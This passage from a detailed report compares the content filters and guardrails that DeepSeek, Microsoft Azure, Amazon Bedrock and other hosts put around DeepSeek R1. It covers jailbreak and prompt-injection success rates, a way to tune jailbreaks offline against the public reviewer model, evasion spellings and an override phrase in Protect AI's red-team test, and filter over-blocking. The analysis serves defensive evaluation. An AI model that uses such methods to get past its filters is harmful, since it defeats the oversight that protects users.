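DeepSeek ran these tests on its own product. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models gave the company no credit for disclosing outside evaluators of the model's risks, or for releasing the code and prompts others would need to repeat its risk tests. The safety report includes the review prompt but not the keyword list.

The results with the filter off are easier to believe, because they are unflattering to DeepSeek and fit the high jailbreak rates that Zhou and colleagues and CAISI found. The results with the filter on have no comparable check. The closest is from Ablove and colleagues, who found that an output filter worked irregularly and could be bypassed. They tested political questions on V3, so their finding doesn't contradict the 4.3%, but it is a reason to doubt that a determined attacker would succeed so rarely. Nothing in the description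 of DeepSeek's 2,232 templates suggests that they were written to beat the filter as well as the model.

GPT-4o's labels agreed with human labels in more than 95% of the cases the team sampled. An error rate of a few per cent is trivial compared with a fall from 85.9% to 4.3%. It matters more for the 4.3% itself and for the 5-point loss of safe answers on direct requests, since both are about as large as the possible error.

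The main test used only deliberately risky questions, so it can't show how often the filter withdraws answers to ordinary ones, such as a pharmacist's about overdoses or a novelist's about a murder. Most ordinary questions probably match no keyword and never reach V3, but a company choosing a filter for customer service would want to know the rate of withdrawn answers, which DeepSeek doesn't report.

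The results for other companies' models include whatever filters those companies use, so the fair comparison is with R1 when its filter is on.

| Model | Direct: unsafe | Direct: rejected | Direct: safe | Jailbreak: unsafe | Jailbreak: rejected | Jailbreak: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, filter on | 8.5 | 27.3 | 64.2 | 4.3 | 87.3 | 8.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 3.6 | 85.7 | 26.2 | 21.9 | 51.9 |
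| o1 | 9.0 | 50.4 | 40.6 | 12.1 | 79.8 | 8.1 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 17.1 | 60.9 | 30.4 | 57.3 | 12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8 | 5.4 | 80.8 | 29.7 | 25.2 | 45.1 |

R1 with its filter has a lower unsafe rate than all four. *DeepSeek-R1* says in its main text that the filter raises the model's safety to "a superior standard". But Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a much larger share of safe answers to direct requests and six times as many under jailbreaks, although about a quarter of its responses to jailbreaks were unsafe. Which service is safer depends on how bad a refusal is. Refusing a request to build a bomb does no harm, but a stock message about changing the subject could be a poor substitute for a careful answer to a question about self-harm.

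Guo and colleagues also suggest that o1 refuses so often because OpenAI uses a strict filter. This is a guess, as is Cisco's similar explanation of o1's resistance. Guo and colleagues' own data fit poorly with their claim that models with public weights are more vulnerable to jailbreaks because they lack filters. Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has public weights, and its unsafe rate under jailbreaks was almost identical to GPT-4o's.

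### DeepSeek's advice to other hosts

Based on these results, Guo and colleagues advise others who offer R1 to add a similar filter, with safety standards adapted to their own needs. A European bank, for instance, could drop the rule about network restrictions and tighten its rules on investment advice.

Much of the design is easy to copy because the review prompt and V3's weights are public. The main cost is running a second very large model, and the keyword list reduces that cost by sending only some conversations to V3. A host willing to pay more could have V3 review every exchange, which would remove the keyword stage as a point of failure. The host could also hold back each answer until the review is finished, but users would have to wait longer.

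A host that copies the design exactly uses a reviewer that attackers can also download. An attacker could search for jailbreaks on a private copy of R1, run V3 alongside it with the published prompt, and keep only the requests that get past both. This testing is less reliable against a host that writes its own standards or uses a different model as the reviewer.

Developers who use R1 through DeepSeek's API, the interface their programs use to call the model directly, can't rely on the company's filter alone. An API manual DeepSeek published before R1 lists "content_filter" among the reasons an answer may stop, so some filtering exists there. But the API terms from DeepSeek (2025), dated the day of R1's release, describe the service as neutral, basic technology. They make developers responsible for their own applications and require them to set up monitoring and guard against misuse.

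## Microsoft Azure's default filter and pre-launch review

When Microsoft put R1 on Azure in January 2025, it used its own filter, Azure AI Content Safety, instead of copying DeepSeek's risk control system. The filter also screens OpenAI's models on Azure. Microsoft announced that R1 had been through a safety review before launch. R1 was due to leave Azure in August 2026, but the same filter covers the newer DeepSeek models that Azure sells.

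### What the filter checks

DeepSeek's filter uses a large language model to judge a conversation against written rules. Azure's filter uses classifiers that rate the severity of text as safe, low, medium or high in each of four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. By default, the service blocks any prompt or response rated medium or high in any category. It doesn't combine ratings across categories, so text rated low in all four goes through.

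Some other classifiers return only yes or no. A jailbreak detector checks the prompt for attempts to make the model go against its training or the developer's instructions. Microsoft says these attempts can range from "intricate roleplay" to subtler methods. Two more classifiers check the response, one for known text such as song lyrics and the other for code that matches public repositories.

| Check | Prompt | Response | Default |
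|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm | Yes | Yes | Blocks medium and high |
| Jailbreak detector | Yes | No | On |
| Known text and known code | No | Yes | On |
| Instructions hidden in documents | Yes | No | Off |

Much of the documentation is about OpenAI's models, so it isn't always obvious which settings applied to R1. These defaults did, because Microsoft applies them to all text models in Foundry, the part of Azure that offers AI models. The catalogue entry for *DeepSeek-R1* also confirms that prompts and responses went through the default filter. The rules for switching the filter off are less uniform.

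In its notes on benchmarks, Microsoft states that the default filter doesn't target cybersecurity, biosecurity or chemical security. A request for a program that secretly records keystrokes contains no hate, sex, violence or self-harm, so both the request and the finished code could pass. The filter might still catch some requests in these areas because its violence category includes weapons and stalking. A user who mentions poison gas or spying on an ex-partner could trigger it.

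This gap matters more for R1 than for most models, because R1 helped with nearly all the cyberattack requests in Zhou and colleagues' tests. Those requests didn't use jailbreaks, so a jailbreak detector would not have caught them. Azure's default filter is therefore weakest on a subject where R1 is especially likely to help. DeepSeek's own safety standards, by contrast, cover advice on hacking. A customer can add a blocklist of terms, but it has the same weakness as DeepSeek's keyword list.

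Copyright is better covered, since the known-text classifier is meant for cases like the song lyrics that R1 writes out on request.

The check for hidden instructions is off by default, although CAISI found that agents built on R1-0528 were far more likely to follow them than those built on American models. The risk was smaller than in CAISI's tests because, according to Microsoft, neither version of R1 could call tools on Azure. R1 couldn't send a phishing email by itself, but an instruction hidden in a document could still distort its summary.

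Microsoft trained and tested the filter's four main classifiers in only eight languages, including English and Chinese, and warns that accuracy may vary in others. Azure listed only English and Chinese for R1, but users can still write prompts in languages outside the eight, such as Bengali.

### A blocked answer, step by step

Suppose a user writing a thriller asks R1 for a scene in which a retired engineer tells his granddaughter how he once blacked out a city. Microsoft's definitions suggest the grades below, but the classifiers' actual output could differ.

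The prompt goes to the classifiers first. It mentions an attack, but in fiction and without praise, which fits the definition of low-severity violence. The classifiers rate it safe in the other three categories. The user hasn't asked R1 to ignore any rules, so the jailbreak detector doesn't flag it, and the prompt goes to R1.

R1 writes the scene, but the engineer's story is so exact that a reader could use it to sabotage a real substation. The response filter then grades the text. Instructions for attacking infrastructure in a way that could cause mass harm count as medium-severity violence, so the service blocks the answer.

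This outcome isn't certain. Violent scenes in fiction can count as low severity, and a classifier that gave more weight to the story than to the instructions would let the answer through. Role-play jailbreaks exploit the same ambiguity.

The application determines what the user sees. Azure returns an HTTP 400 error, a standard code for a rejected request, when it blocks a prompt, but it can return a success code with no text when it blocks a response. An application that checks only for errors might show the user a blank screen. In rare cases with longer responses, the service returns part of the text, and R1's responses are often long.

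When the filter blocks an answer, the customer still pays for running both R1 and the filter. If the jailbreak detector blocks a prompt, Microsoft Defender for Cloud, a separate monitoring product, can also alert the customer's security staff. Microsoft says the alert can include the user's IP address and the suspicious prompt.

### Loosening the filter or turning it off

Customers can choose a different threshold for each category, and can set thresholds for prompts and responses separately. The table shows what happens to the thriller scene if the customer changes the violence threshold for both.

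| Threshold | Prompt (low) | Response (medium) | What the application receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Blocked | R1 never writes it | An error |
| Medium (default) | Passes | Blocked | No text, marked as filtered |
| High | Passes | Passes | The full scene |
| Off | Passes | Passes | The full scene |

A lower threshold makes the filter stricter, but Microsoft labels the settings the wrong way round in two of its guides. In the guide to guardrails, Microsoft correctly explains that the "low" setting flags anything of low severity or above, but then labels it the least restrictive and "high" the most restrictive. The guide to severity levels contains the same mistake. A customer who trusted the labels could choose "high" for extra safety and let through the medium-severity content that the default blocks.

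Some customers have good reasons to loosen the filter. Microsoft's definition of medium-severity violence includes historical references to the Holocaust that don't endorse it. The definition of safe content makes an exception for history and education, so the classifier may pass a school lesson, but a publisher of history books might not want to depend on that. Raising the threshold to allow these references would also allow instructions for violent acts, which are medium severity too.

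Tightening the filter can also block people who need help. Microsoft's example of low-severity self-harm content is a message from someone who is grieving for a friend and asks for advice about thoughts of self-harm. The default setting lets this message through to the model, but the strictest setting returns an error.

When R1 launched, customers could easily turn the filter off. Microsoft offered R1 through a serverless endpoint, where Microsoft runs the machines and the customer pays for use. According to Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)*, customers can disable filtering on such an endpoint with a toggle. They can also lose it unintentionally, because if a developer connects through an interface other than Microsoft's Model Inference API, the filter doesn't run unless the developer adds it separately.

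Microsoft's current rules are stricter. For models that Azure sells directly, only customers with Microsoft's approval can turn the filter off. Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, written mainly for OpenAI's models, adds that only "managed customers" may apply for full control and that nobody can currently become one. But without approval, any customer can raise all four thresholds to high and, according to the same guide, turn off the jailbreak detector. Together, those changes leave little more than a filter for the most extreme content.

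Filtering also depends on how a customer runs the model. In Azure's second arrangement, managed compute, customers rent machines by the hour to run models from outside sources such as Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Microsoft doesn't build filtering into this arrangement, so the model's output reaches users unfiltered unless customers connect the filter themselves.

### What Microsoft disclosed about its review

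When Microsoft launched R1 on Azure, it said the model had "undergone rigorous red teaming and safety evaluations", including automated tests of its behaviour and extensive security reviews. It didn't name the tests or give any results. The announcement came nine days after R1's release, which was enough time for a basic test, since Cisco published one two days after the announcement, but left little time for experts to probe the model by hand.

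It is also unclear what the security reviews covered. They may have included, for example, a check for malicious code in the model's files, which would be useful to a customer but wouldn't show how R1 responds to a dangerous request.

Microsoft's later statements didn't give the missing details. A post on its security blog the following week repeated the claim almost word for word and described the review as similar to those for other models in the catalogue. In June, Moneypenny (2025) wrote in *DeepSeek-R1-0528 is now available on Azure AI Foundry* that the updated model had been through "Azure's safety evaluations". She no longer mentioned red teaming, and she called the security reviews "automated" rather than "extensive". She did report that researchers had found that R1-0528 scored below other models on safety and jailbreak tests, at about the same level as the original R1.

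Microsoft's *DeepSeek-R1-0528*, the model's entry in the Azure catalogue, states that "Microsoft and external researchers" found R1 "less aligned than other models", meaning it seems to have had less safety training. As a result, it is more likely to produce harmful content and scores lower on safety and jailbreak benchmarks. Microsoft advises customers to use the content filter and run their own evaluations, and warns that the reasoning text may be more harmful than the final answer.

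The original R1's catalogue entry carries the same warning. Its safety evaluations field reads "The provider has not supplied this information." When Microsoft last updated the entry in December 2025, DeepSeek, the provider, had already published a safety report in *Nature* with the most detailed public figures on R1's safety.

The catalogue's warning is more useful than the launch statement because it reports a finding, and an unflattering one for a product Microsoft was selling. The finding is consistent with those of Cisco, Zhou and colleagues, and CAISI. The warning also shows that Microsoft had some results of its own, but not whether they came from the review before launch or from later tests, so it is unclear whether Microsoft knew about the problem when it called its red teaming rigorous.

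### How the catalogue scores safety

Microsoft publishes a method for comparing the safety of models in its catalogue. In *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry*, Liu (2025) announced rankings based on HarmBench, with separate lists for standard, contextual and copyright requests. The overall ranking combines the attack success rates from all three.

The measure's name is misleading because Microsoft doesn't use any attacks. It sends HarmBench's requests as they are, with the content filter off, and counts how often the model complies. The result shows how the unfiltered model responds to direct requests, but not how well it resists jailbreaks or how safe it is behind Azure's filter.

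A ranking based only on direct requests leaves out most of R1's safety problem. In DeepSeek's tests without a filter, R1 gave unsafe answers more than three times as often under jailbreaks as on direct requests. Such a ranking could rate two models about the same even if one of them gave unsafe answers to nearly every jailbreak. It could also make R1 look less safe than the filtered service that most Azure customers used, especially for requests about violence or self-harm.

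The overall rate also depends on how the three rates are combined, and Liu doesn't give the weights. A model that fails 10% of both the standard and the contextual requests and 90% of the copyright ones would have an overall rate of 30% if every request counted equally, because copyright requests make up a quarter of the set. The rate would be 37% if each of the three groups counted equally.

Microsoft runs one of its safety benchmarks with the filter on. The benchmark tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, so a higher score is worse. But the filter doesn't target these subjects, so it probably has little effect on the score. Microsoft therefore has no leaderboard that measures the filter's effect.

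Liu acknowledges that HarmBench covers a limited set of topics and that such benchmarks can overstate or understate a model's safety in real use. The specifications in R1-0528's catalogue entry include a quality index of 0.87 but no safety score.

### What a customer can conclude from the review

A customer might reason that Microsoft wouldn't sell a model that had done badly in its review. Whether that is a good argument depends on how Microsoft treats models that do badly. In terms of odds,

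$$\frac{P(\text{safe} \mid \text{listed})}{P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{listed})} = \frac{P(\text{safe})}{P(\text{unsafe})} \times \frac{P(\text{listed} \mid \text{safe})}{P(\text{listed} \mid \text{unsafe})}$$

Here "safe" means that the model resists most jailbreaks, and "listed" means that Microsoft sells it after a review. If Microsoft listed every safe model and 90% of unsafe ones, a customer who initially thought a model had a 50% chance of being safe would be only 53% confident after learning it was listed. The real percentages are unknown, but Microsoft kept selling R1 after finding it less aligned than other models, which is evidence that the share of unsafe models it lists isn't close to zero.

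The review can still be useful. Microsoft may have rejected models with worse problems, such as hidden malicious code, and customers wouldn't hear about those. It may also have decided that R1 was acceptable with the filter on. In that case, its approval doesn't show that R1 is acceptable when a customer turns the filter off. Microsoft hasn't disclosed whether it tested R1 with the filter, without it or both.

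Microsoft has reason to keep some details of its review private, because a list of successful jailbreaks would help attackers. It could still publish failure rates and the number of prompts, as DeepSeek did for R1. Without those figures, a customer can't compare the review with anyone else's test or tell whether an update made the model safer.

Microsoft says customers should run their own evaluations of all models, including those it has reviewed. It says it evaluates models sold directly by Azure against its own Responsible AI standards, but not models from companies such as Anthropic or Fireworks AI. In June 2026 the catalogue offered DeepSeek-V3.1 both directly and through Fireworks, and Microsoft had evaluated only the direct listing.

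Azure's tools for these evaluations mostly test for the same things as the filter: hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm, jailbreaks and copied material. A customer who uses only these tools could get good results and still miss the gap on hacking. A better evaluation would add requests that reflect the application's own risks and use the same filter settings that users will face.

If a customer sends 300 independent test prompts and gets no harmful answers, the true failure rate for prompts like those could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a service that received 10,000 such prompts a month could produce about 100 harmful answers.

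### DeepSeek models on Azure now

In a schedule published in June 2026, Microsoft set R1-0528 to retire on 13 July and the original R1 on 13 August. Once a model retires, Azure stops running it and returns an error to any application that still calls it. If Microsoft kept to those dates, customers can no longer buy either version directly from Azure. Microsoft named no replacement for either version in the schedule, but it directed users of two older V3 models, also due to retire in July, to DeepSeek's V4 models.

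V3.2 and a variant called V3.2-Speciale were generally available in June with no retirement date. The catalogue has since listed two V4 models as sold directly by Azure. Microsoft's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* describes the official release of the smaller model, which replaced a preview version. Microsoft's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* covers a version dated 23 April 2026. Concordia AI assessed the safety of a later version of V4 Pro, so its results may not apply to the April version.

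Microsoft bills customers for these models through their Azure subscriptions, provides support and includes them in its service-level agreements, which are promises about things like uptime. When V4 Flash launched in April, Microsoft charged $1.03 per million input tokens and $4.12 per million output tokens. The default filter applies, and customers need approval to turn it off.

Microsoft promotes the new V4 Flash for agents, so the filter's treatment of hidden instructions matters more than it did for R1. An agent built with Azure's agent service uses the filter settings of its underlying model unless the developer gives the agent its own, which replace the model's completely, even if they are weaker. Azure can also scan what an agent sends to a tool and what the tool returns, but this feature is still in preview and the developer has to set it up.

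## Optional guardrails on Amazon Bedrock and other hosts

On Amazon Bedrock, R1 runs without a content filter unless the customer builds a guardrail and connects it, whereas Azure filtered R1 unless the customer turned the filter off. Google, Snowflake and Databricks also left the choice to the customer. A guardrail can cover more than Azure's default filter, including crime and hacking, but its coverage depends on how the customer sets it up.

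### What a guardrail can contain

AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists six kinds of safeguard that a guardrail can combine. Three can block harmful requests, and the others mainly protect privacy or accuracy.

| Safeguard | How it works | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Content filters | Classifiers look for hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks | Harmful requests and jailbreaks |
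| Denied topics | The customer describes a subject to block and gives example prompts | Harmful requests, or a company's own rules |
| Word filters | The service looks for exact words or phrases | Profanity, competitors' names |
| Sensitive information filters | The service detects personal data, such as addresses, and blocks or masks it | Privacy |
| Contextual grounding checks | The service compares an answer with a source text and with the user's question | Accuracy |
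| Automated Reasoning checks | The service tests an answer against a set of logical rules | Accuracy |

The content filters matter most for R1. AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* defines the misconduct category as text that seeks or provides information about committing crimes, or about harming or defrauding people. This includes the request for a keystroke recorder, which Azure's default filter could miss.

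The finished program may be harder to detect than the request for it. Bedrock has two versions of its content filters and denied topics, Classic and Standard. AWS introduced Standard in June 2025, three months after it launched the fully managed R1. In *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025), AWS says Standard is better at detecting reworded prompts, defends better against prompt attacks and supports more languages. Standard also checks for harmful content in code, including comments and function names. But a keystroke recorder can have harmless comments and function names, so even Standard might miss it.

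On Bedrock, customers set each content filter to none, low, medium or high, the strictest setting, with separate controls for prompts and responses. On Azure, "high" is the loosest setting short of turning the filter off, so copying a "high" setting from one service to the other would have the opposite of the intended effect. Azure's classifiers grade the severity of a text, while Bedrock's produce a confidence score for whether it belongs to a category. A stronger setting on Bedrock blocks text at lower confidence.

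A customer can also set a filter to detect harmful content without blocking it. This helps the customer see how many ordinary requests the filter would stop before turning on blocking for real users. Harmful answers still reach users unless the customer switches the filter to blocking.

How well denied topics and word filters work depends on what the customer writes. AWS gives the example of a bank that blocks requests for illegal investment advice. Word filters need an exact match, so a misspelling gets past them, as it can with DeepSeek's keyword list. In its launch post for the managed R1, AWS demonstrated a guardrail that blocks the word "politics". That guardrail alone would not change how R1 answers questions about nerve agents.

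The two accuracy checks don't detect dangerous content, so correct instructions for making a poison could pass both. The grounding check is for applications that give the model documents to work from. It flags answers that add facts missing from those documents or that don't address the question. When Amazon announced the managed R1 on its news site, it said AWS recommended guardrails "to detect and prevent hallucinations". A customer who followed only that advice could turn on just the two accuracy checks, which do the least to protect R1 against jailbreaks.

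AWS's *Protect your DeepSeek model deployments with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* gives better advice. It lists filters for prompt attacks, harmful content, restricted topics and sensitive information as critical for models with public weights.

### Two ways to use a guardrail

The simpler way to apply a guardrail is to include its ID and version number in the request that the application sends to R1. Bedrock then checks the prompt and the answer, but not R1's reasoning text.

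The other way is a separate call that AWS describes in AWS's *ApplyGuardrail*. It checks a piece of text without running any model, so the developer's own program has to carry out each step:

1. The program sends the user's message to the guardrail, labelled as input.
2. The guardrail returns one of two results, "NONE" or "GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED". If it intervened, the program shows the preset message and never calls R1.
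3. If the message passed, the program sends it to R1 and waits for the answer.
4. The program sends the answer to the guardrail, labelled as output, and shows the user whatever the guardrail allows.

ApplyGuardrail is more flexible because it works with any model, including one that runs outside Amazon. A program can also use it at other points, for example to check a document before adding it to a prompt. But it gives the developer more chances to make mistakes. If the developer leaves out step 4, the guardrail filters only the prompt.

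Developers can also miss a block, because the call returns a success code even when a guardrail intervenes, as Azure's filter sometimes does. A program that checks only for errors would then pass the blocked prompt on to R1. If the call itself fails, for instance because the program sends too many requests at once or the service is down, the developer has to decide whether R1 should answer anyway. On Azure, Microsoft has already decided to let the request through unfiltered when the filter fails.

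The earliest customers may not have had a choice between the two methods. R1 first reached Bedrock through its Marketplace, where it supported only ApplyGuardrail, according to an answer to *Bedrock Guardrails with DeepSeek* on AWS re:Post, Amazon's support forum. The same was true on SageMaker JumpStart, another Amazon service for running models. Anyone who wanted protection there had to write the checks into their own program. However, AWS's post on protecting DeepSeek models describes attaching a guardrail to the call as suitable for Marketplace models, so Amazon may have lifted the limit soon after launch. The managed version that arrived in March supports both kinds of model call that can include a guardrail.

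Developers can also mark part of a prompt so that the guardrail checks only what the user typed and skips the standing instructions, search results and earlier messages. This should reduce false alarms. But if the guardrail skips search results, an instruction an attacker has planted in a web page reaches R1 unchecked. A jailbreak spread over several messages could also be harder to spot without the earlier ones.

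According to Enterprise AI World's *AWS Introduces New Policy Guardrails for Safeguarding GenAI*, AWS later let administrators make a guardrail mandatory for every model call. A company with many developers then doesn't have to rely on each of them to remember it. At the same time, AWS let customers apply a guardrail's policies to only prompts or only responses, which saves time but removes one of the two checks.

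### R1 on Bedrock without a guardrail

AWS wrote in its launch post that it would "strongly recommend" guardrails for R1, and its *DeepSeek in Amazon Bedrock* "highly recommends" them. But the sample code in the launch post and on Bedrock's model card for R1, *DeepSeek-R1*, calls the model without one, so a developer who copies either example gets a working application with no guardrail.

Some protection remains in that case, but AWS doesn't describe any of it as a filter on R1's answers. AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock* gives three reasons a request on Bedrock might fail. The model's developer may have trained it to refuse, the developer's usage policy may forbid the request, or Bedrock's abuse detection may be involved. R1's refusal training comes from DeepSeek, and most jailbreaks get past it. A usage policy can forbid a request, but it doesn't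 stop the model from answering.

Abuse detection is the least clear of these. In a post on its security blog, AWS writes that Bedrock "might implement automated abuse detection mechanisms" to identify possible breaches of AWS's policies or the model developer's. AWS doesn't specify whether the system blocks answers or does something else when someone misuses R1. In the same post, it treats further screening of prompts as something for customers to add.

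Amazon also scans for security flaws in the software packages that contain the models. It accepts model files only in the Safetensors format, which helps prevent a file from running hidden code. These checks protect the customer's systems from a tampered download and have no effect on what R1 writes.

A guardrail mainly protects a business from its own users. A customer who wants harmful answers can leave it out, so that only R1's training and Amazon's abuse detection remain to prevent misuse. That customer could also download R1 and run it privately, but the hardware is expensive. Bhagwat estimates in *Introducing DeepSeek R1 Model-as-a-service on Vertex AI Model Garden* that R1-0528 typically needs at least eight NVIDIA H200 chips. On Bedrock, the customer could pay by the token instead. Hosting R1 without a filter therefore makes misuse cheaper, even though anyone can already download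 the weights.

### Protect AI's test

The best public evidence on guardrails for R1 comes from the security company Protect AI, which tested Bedrock's managed R1 in April 2025. *Building Robust LLM Guardrails for DeepSeek-R1 in Amazon Bedrock* (Protect AI, 2025) describes how the company attacked the model, used the results to build a guardrail and then tested the guardrail.

Protect AI's red-teaming program, Recon, first ran a library of attacks against R1 with no guardrail, and 560 succeeded. This is good evidence that Bedrock's standard protections don't stop most of what R1 itself lets through. The largest groups were 224 jailbreaks and 157 prompt injections. Another 96 used evasion, disguising harmful content, for instance as "c0c@ine". Recon rated 105 of the successes critical, 297 high, 106 medium and 52 low.

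Protect AI doesn't report how many attacks failed, so these numbers don't give an attack success rate. *Protect DeepSeek model deployments with Protect AI and Amazon Bedrock* describes Recon's library as containing hundreds of known attacks. If that means fewer than a thousand and Recon counted each attack once, more than half succeeded. But Recon may have run some attacks several times.

Protect AI built its guardrail from the 105 critical attacks. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet five examples from each category and asked it to explain how the attacks worked and recommend defences. The guardrail had high-strength content filters and a list of denied topics, such as "Jailbreak Attempts". It also blocked phrases such as "ignore instructions" and used text patterns to catch role-play. Protect AI added masking for personal data and a grounding check, although neither has much to do with jailbreaks.

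A script then ran the same 105 critical attacks against the guardrail, which blocked 90 of them (85.71%). The script took 75 seconds, which is probably too fast for R1 to have answered each prompt in turn, so the test seems to have checked only the prompts. A complete service would also have checked R1's responses and might have stopped some of the 15 attacks that got through.

More importantly, it overstates the protection, because the team tested the guardrail on the same attacks it had used to build it. If one attack contains the spelling "c0c@ine" and the team adds that spelling to the word filter, the filter will catch the attack on the next run but may still miss "coca1ne". Text patterns and example prompts have the same problem, because they may fit the wording of the known attacks instead of the method behind them.

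The overlap was smaller than it first appears. With six categories and five examples from each, Claude saw at most 30 of the 105 attacks. If the guardrail blocked all 30, its rate on the other 75 was

$$\frac{90 - 30}{105 - 30} = \frac{60}{75} = 80\%$$

If the guardrail missed any of the 30 examples Claude had seen, its rate on the others was higher. So it did more than recognise those examples, assuming nobody adjusted it after looking at the rest. But all 105 attacks came from the same library and many probably share a template, so the test doesn't show how well the guardrail would handle a new kind of attack.

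No one in the test tried to beat the guardrail, either. Recon had chosen its attacks for use against models, and the script sent each one unchanged. A real attacker who receives the preset message can reword the prompt and try again. If each attempt had an independent 14.3% chance of getting past the prompt filter, at least one of five would succeed 54% of the time, and an attacker would also learn from each failure.

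Protect AI could have tested the guardrail more fairly by setting aside some attacks, or better still whole categories of attack, before building it. It also left out the other 455 successful attacks from the scripted test, including the 297 rated high.

The company scanned R1 again with the guardrail on. It reports that the overall risk score fell from medium to low but doesn't give the number of successful attacks, so readers can check only the 85.71% in its printed output. In its summary, the company writes that the guardrail blocked "100% of tested critical threats", which contradicts the 85.71% unless it refers to the second scan.

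### Harmless requests that a guardrail blocks

The second scan also found "a few" false positives, legitimate requests that the guardrail blocked. Protect AI doesn't say how many there were or describe a separate test on ordinary requests.

The guardrail's settings might block some ordinary requests. One of the example prompts for the jailbreak topic asks for a story about a character who needs to do something harmful, a description that fits most crime fiction. The blocked phrases include "system prompt", so a developer who asks R1 for help writing one would get the preset message instead.

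Even a low false-positive rate can matter because most prompts aren't attacks. Suppose an application receives 100,000 prompts, of which 100 are attacks. A guardrail that blocks 86% of attacks and 2% of harmless prompts would stop 86 attacks and 1,998 harmless prompts, so about 96% of the blocked prompts would be harmless. The 2% is only an illustration, but a customer needs the real figure to judge whether a guardrail is worth using, and Protect AI's test doesn't provide it.

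Protect AI suggests adjusting the grounding check and making the text patterns more precise. It also recommends another of its own products, Layer, for reducing false positives. The company has an interest in the results because it sells Recon, the program that found the attacks. It is also a commercial partner of AWS, and staff from both companies wrote the post by Raina and colleagues. The 560 successes are still believable because Zhou and colleagues and DeepSeek itself also found that most jailbreaks work on R1, but the claim of 100% has no similar support.

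### What other hosts offered

Google, Snowflake and Databricks each offered a filter that customers could use with R1 or a distilled version of it, but none turned it on by default.

Google Cloud ran R1-0528 as a managed service and, in *DeepSeek models*, told customers to combine the model with Model Armor, a separate product that screens prompts and responses, "for production-ready safety". This wording implies that Google didn't consider the model ready for real users without Model Armor. Bhagwat's launch post promotes the service's security, privacy controls and compliance but doesn't mention a content filter.

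Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses business data, offered R1 with an optional filter called Cortex Guard, which customers could turn on by adding "guardrails: true" to their request. The filter checks only responses. It substitutes a short notice for any it links to violent crime, hate, sexual content, self-harm or similar harms. Snowflake's announcement includes one code example with the filter on and another, for applications outside Snowflake, without it. As on Bedrock, whether a developer had this protection could depend on which example they copied.

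Databricks' *Serve DeepSeek R1 (Distilled Llama 70B) using provisioned throughput* explains how customers of Databricks, another data platform, could download their own copy of the 70B distilled model, register it and run it on Databricks' machines. Customers can configure filters for each endpoint, the address that an application calls. Databricks uses Llama Guard 2, a small safety model from Meta, to detect content such as violent crime and hate speech.

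Together AI, which specialises in running models with public weights, offered both the original R1 and R1-0528. It listed versions of Llama Guard as separate models, so a developer could have called one before and after calling R1, much as with ApplyGuardrail. Together AI's *Deprecations* records when the company removed these models but doesn't state whether it filtered R1 by default.

| Host | Version of R1 | Filter available | On by default? | Status in early December 2026 |
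|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | R1 | Guardrails | No | Existing customers only |
| Google Cloud | R1-0528 | Model Armor | No | Managed service due to end in October; customers can run their own copy |
| Snowflake | R1 | Cortex Guard, for responses only | No | Due to end in July |
| Databricks | R1 distilled, 70B | Llama Guard 2 | No | Customers supply the model |
| Together AI | R1 and R1-0528 | Llama Guard, as a separate model | Not stated | No longer available by the token |

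NVIDIA's trial service for R1 followed the same pattern. Developers could connect it to NeMo Guardrails, the company's filtering software, by following separate instructions. IBM may be an exception. It told customers in *Open source DeepSeek R1 Distilled Models now available on watsonx.ai* that they could "take advantage of" the platform's "built-in guardrails", which could mean a filter that is already on or one that customers have to turn on.

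### Why the default matters

Hosts have good reasons to leave filtering to the customer. AWS points out that safety mechanisms can't distinguish malicious intent from a legitimate need. Its examples are police analysts who read threats, health workers who process notes about people in crisis and moderators who review abusive posts. A standard filter could block much of that work. Customers who design their own guardrails can also add rules that no general filter would include.

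But an optional filter does nothing for applications whose developers never turn it on. If a host's customers keep the filter on for a share $a$ of harmful requests, and the filter stops a share $b$ of the harmful answers it checks, then the share it stops across the whole service is

$$a \times b$$

A host can't judge its protection from the quality of its filter alone, because the filter only works on the requests it covers. In a hypothetical example, an optional filter that stops 90% of harmful answers but covers only 40% of harmful requests stops 36% overall, while a weaker default filter that stops 60% and covers 95% of requests stops 57%. None of the hosts has published the share of R1 traffic that it filtered.

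Developers who haven't thought about jailbreaks most need a default filter, and they are the least likely to build a guardrail themselves. For a model with R1's record, turning on a basic filter by default would have been safer than recommending that customers add one. Customers such as a police force or hospital could still have loosened it. A default filter would have done little about customers who wanted harmful answers, unless the host also required approval to turn it off, as Microsoft now does for models Azure sells directly.

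### Who still serves R1

By December 2026, most of these hosts had dropped R1 or scheduled its removal. Amazon still runs it on Bedrock, but only in three US regions. It closed the model to new customers on 30 September 2026 and will shut it down on 30 March 2027, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*. Existing customers may lose access sooner if they don't use it for 15 days.

Together AI removed R1 from its pay-per-token service on 14 May 2026. According to Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for June 2026*, calls to R1 would fail after 10 July. Google Cloud scheduled its managed R1-0528 to retire on 21 October, and it now lists only two versions of V4.1 Flash as managed DeepSeek models. Baseten, a smaller host, had already ended its R1-0528 service in December 2025. Its *Model API Deprecation (DeepSeek R1 0528)* directed customers to V3.2.

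Customers can still run R1 on machines they rent. Google suggests this as the alternative to its managed service, and Together AI rents machines by the month for models it has removed. These customers have to arrange any filter themselves, but they control which version they run, which wasn't always true on a shared service. Together AI lists a redirect that sends requests for the original R1 to R1-0528, and under its rules it can make such switches after three days' notice, including for changes to a model's safety training. A customer who had tested a guardrail with the original R1 could therefore have ended up applying it to different weights.

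## MAI-DS-R1, Microsoft's retrained version of R1

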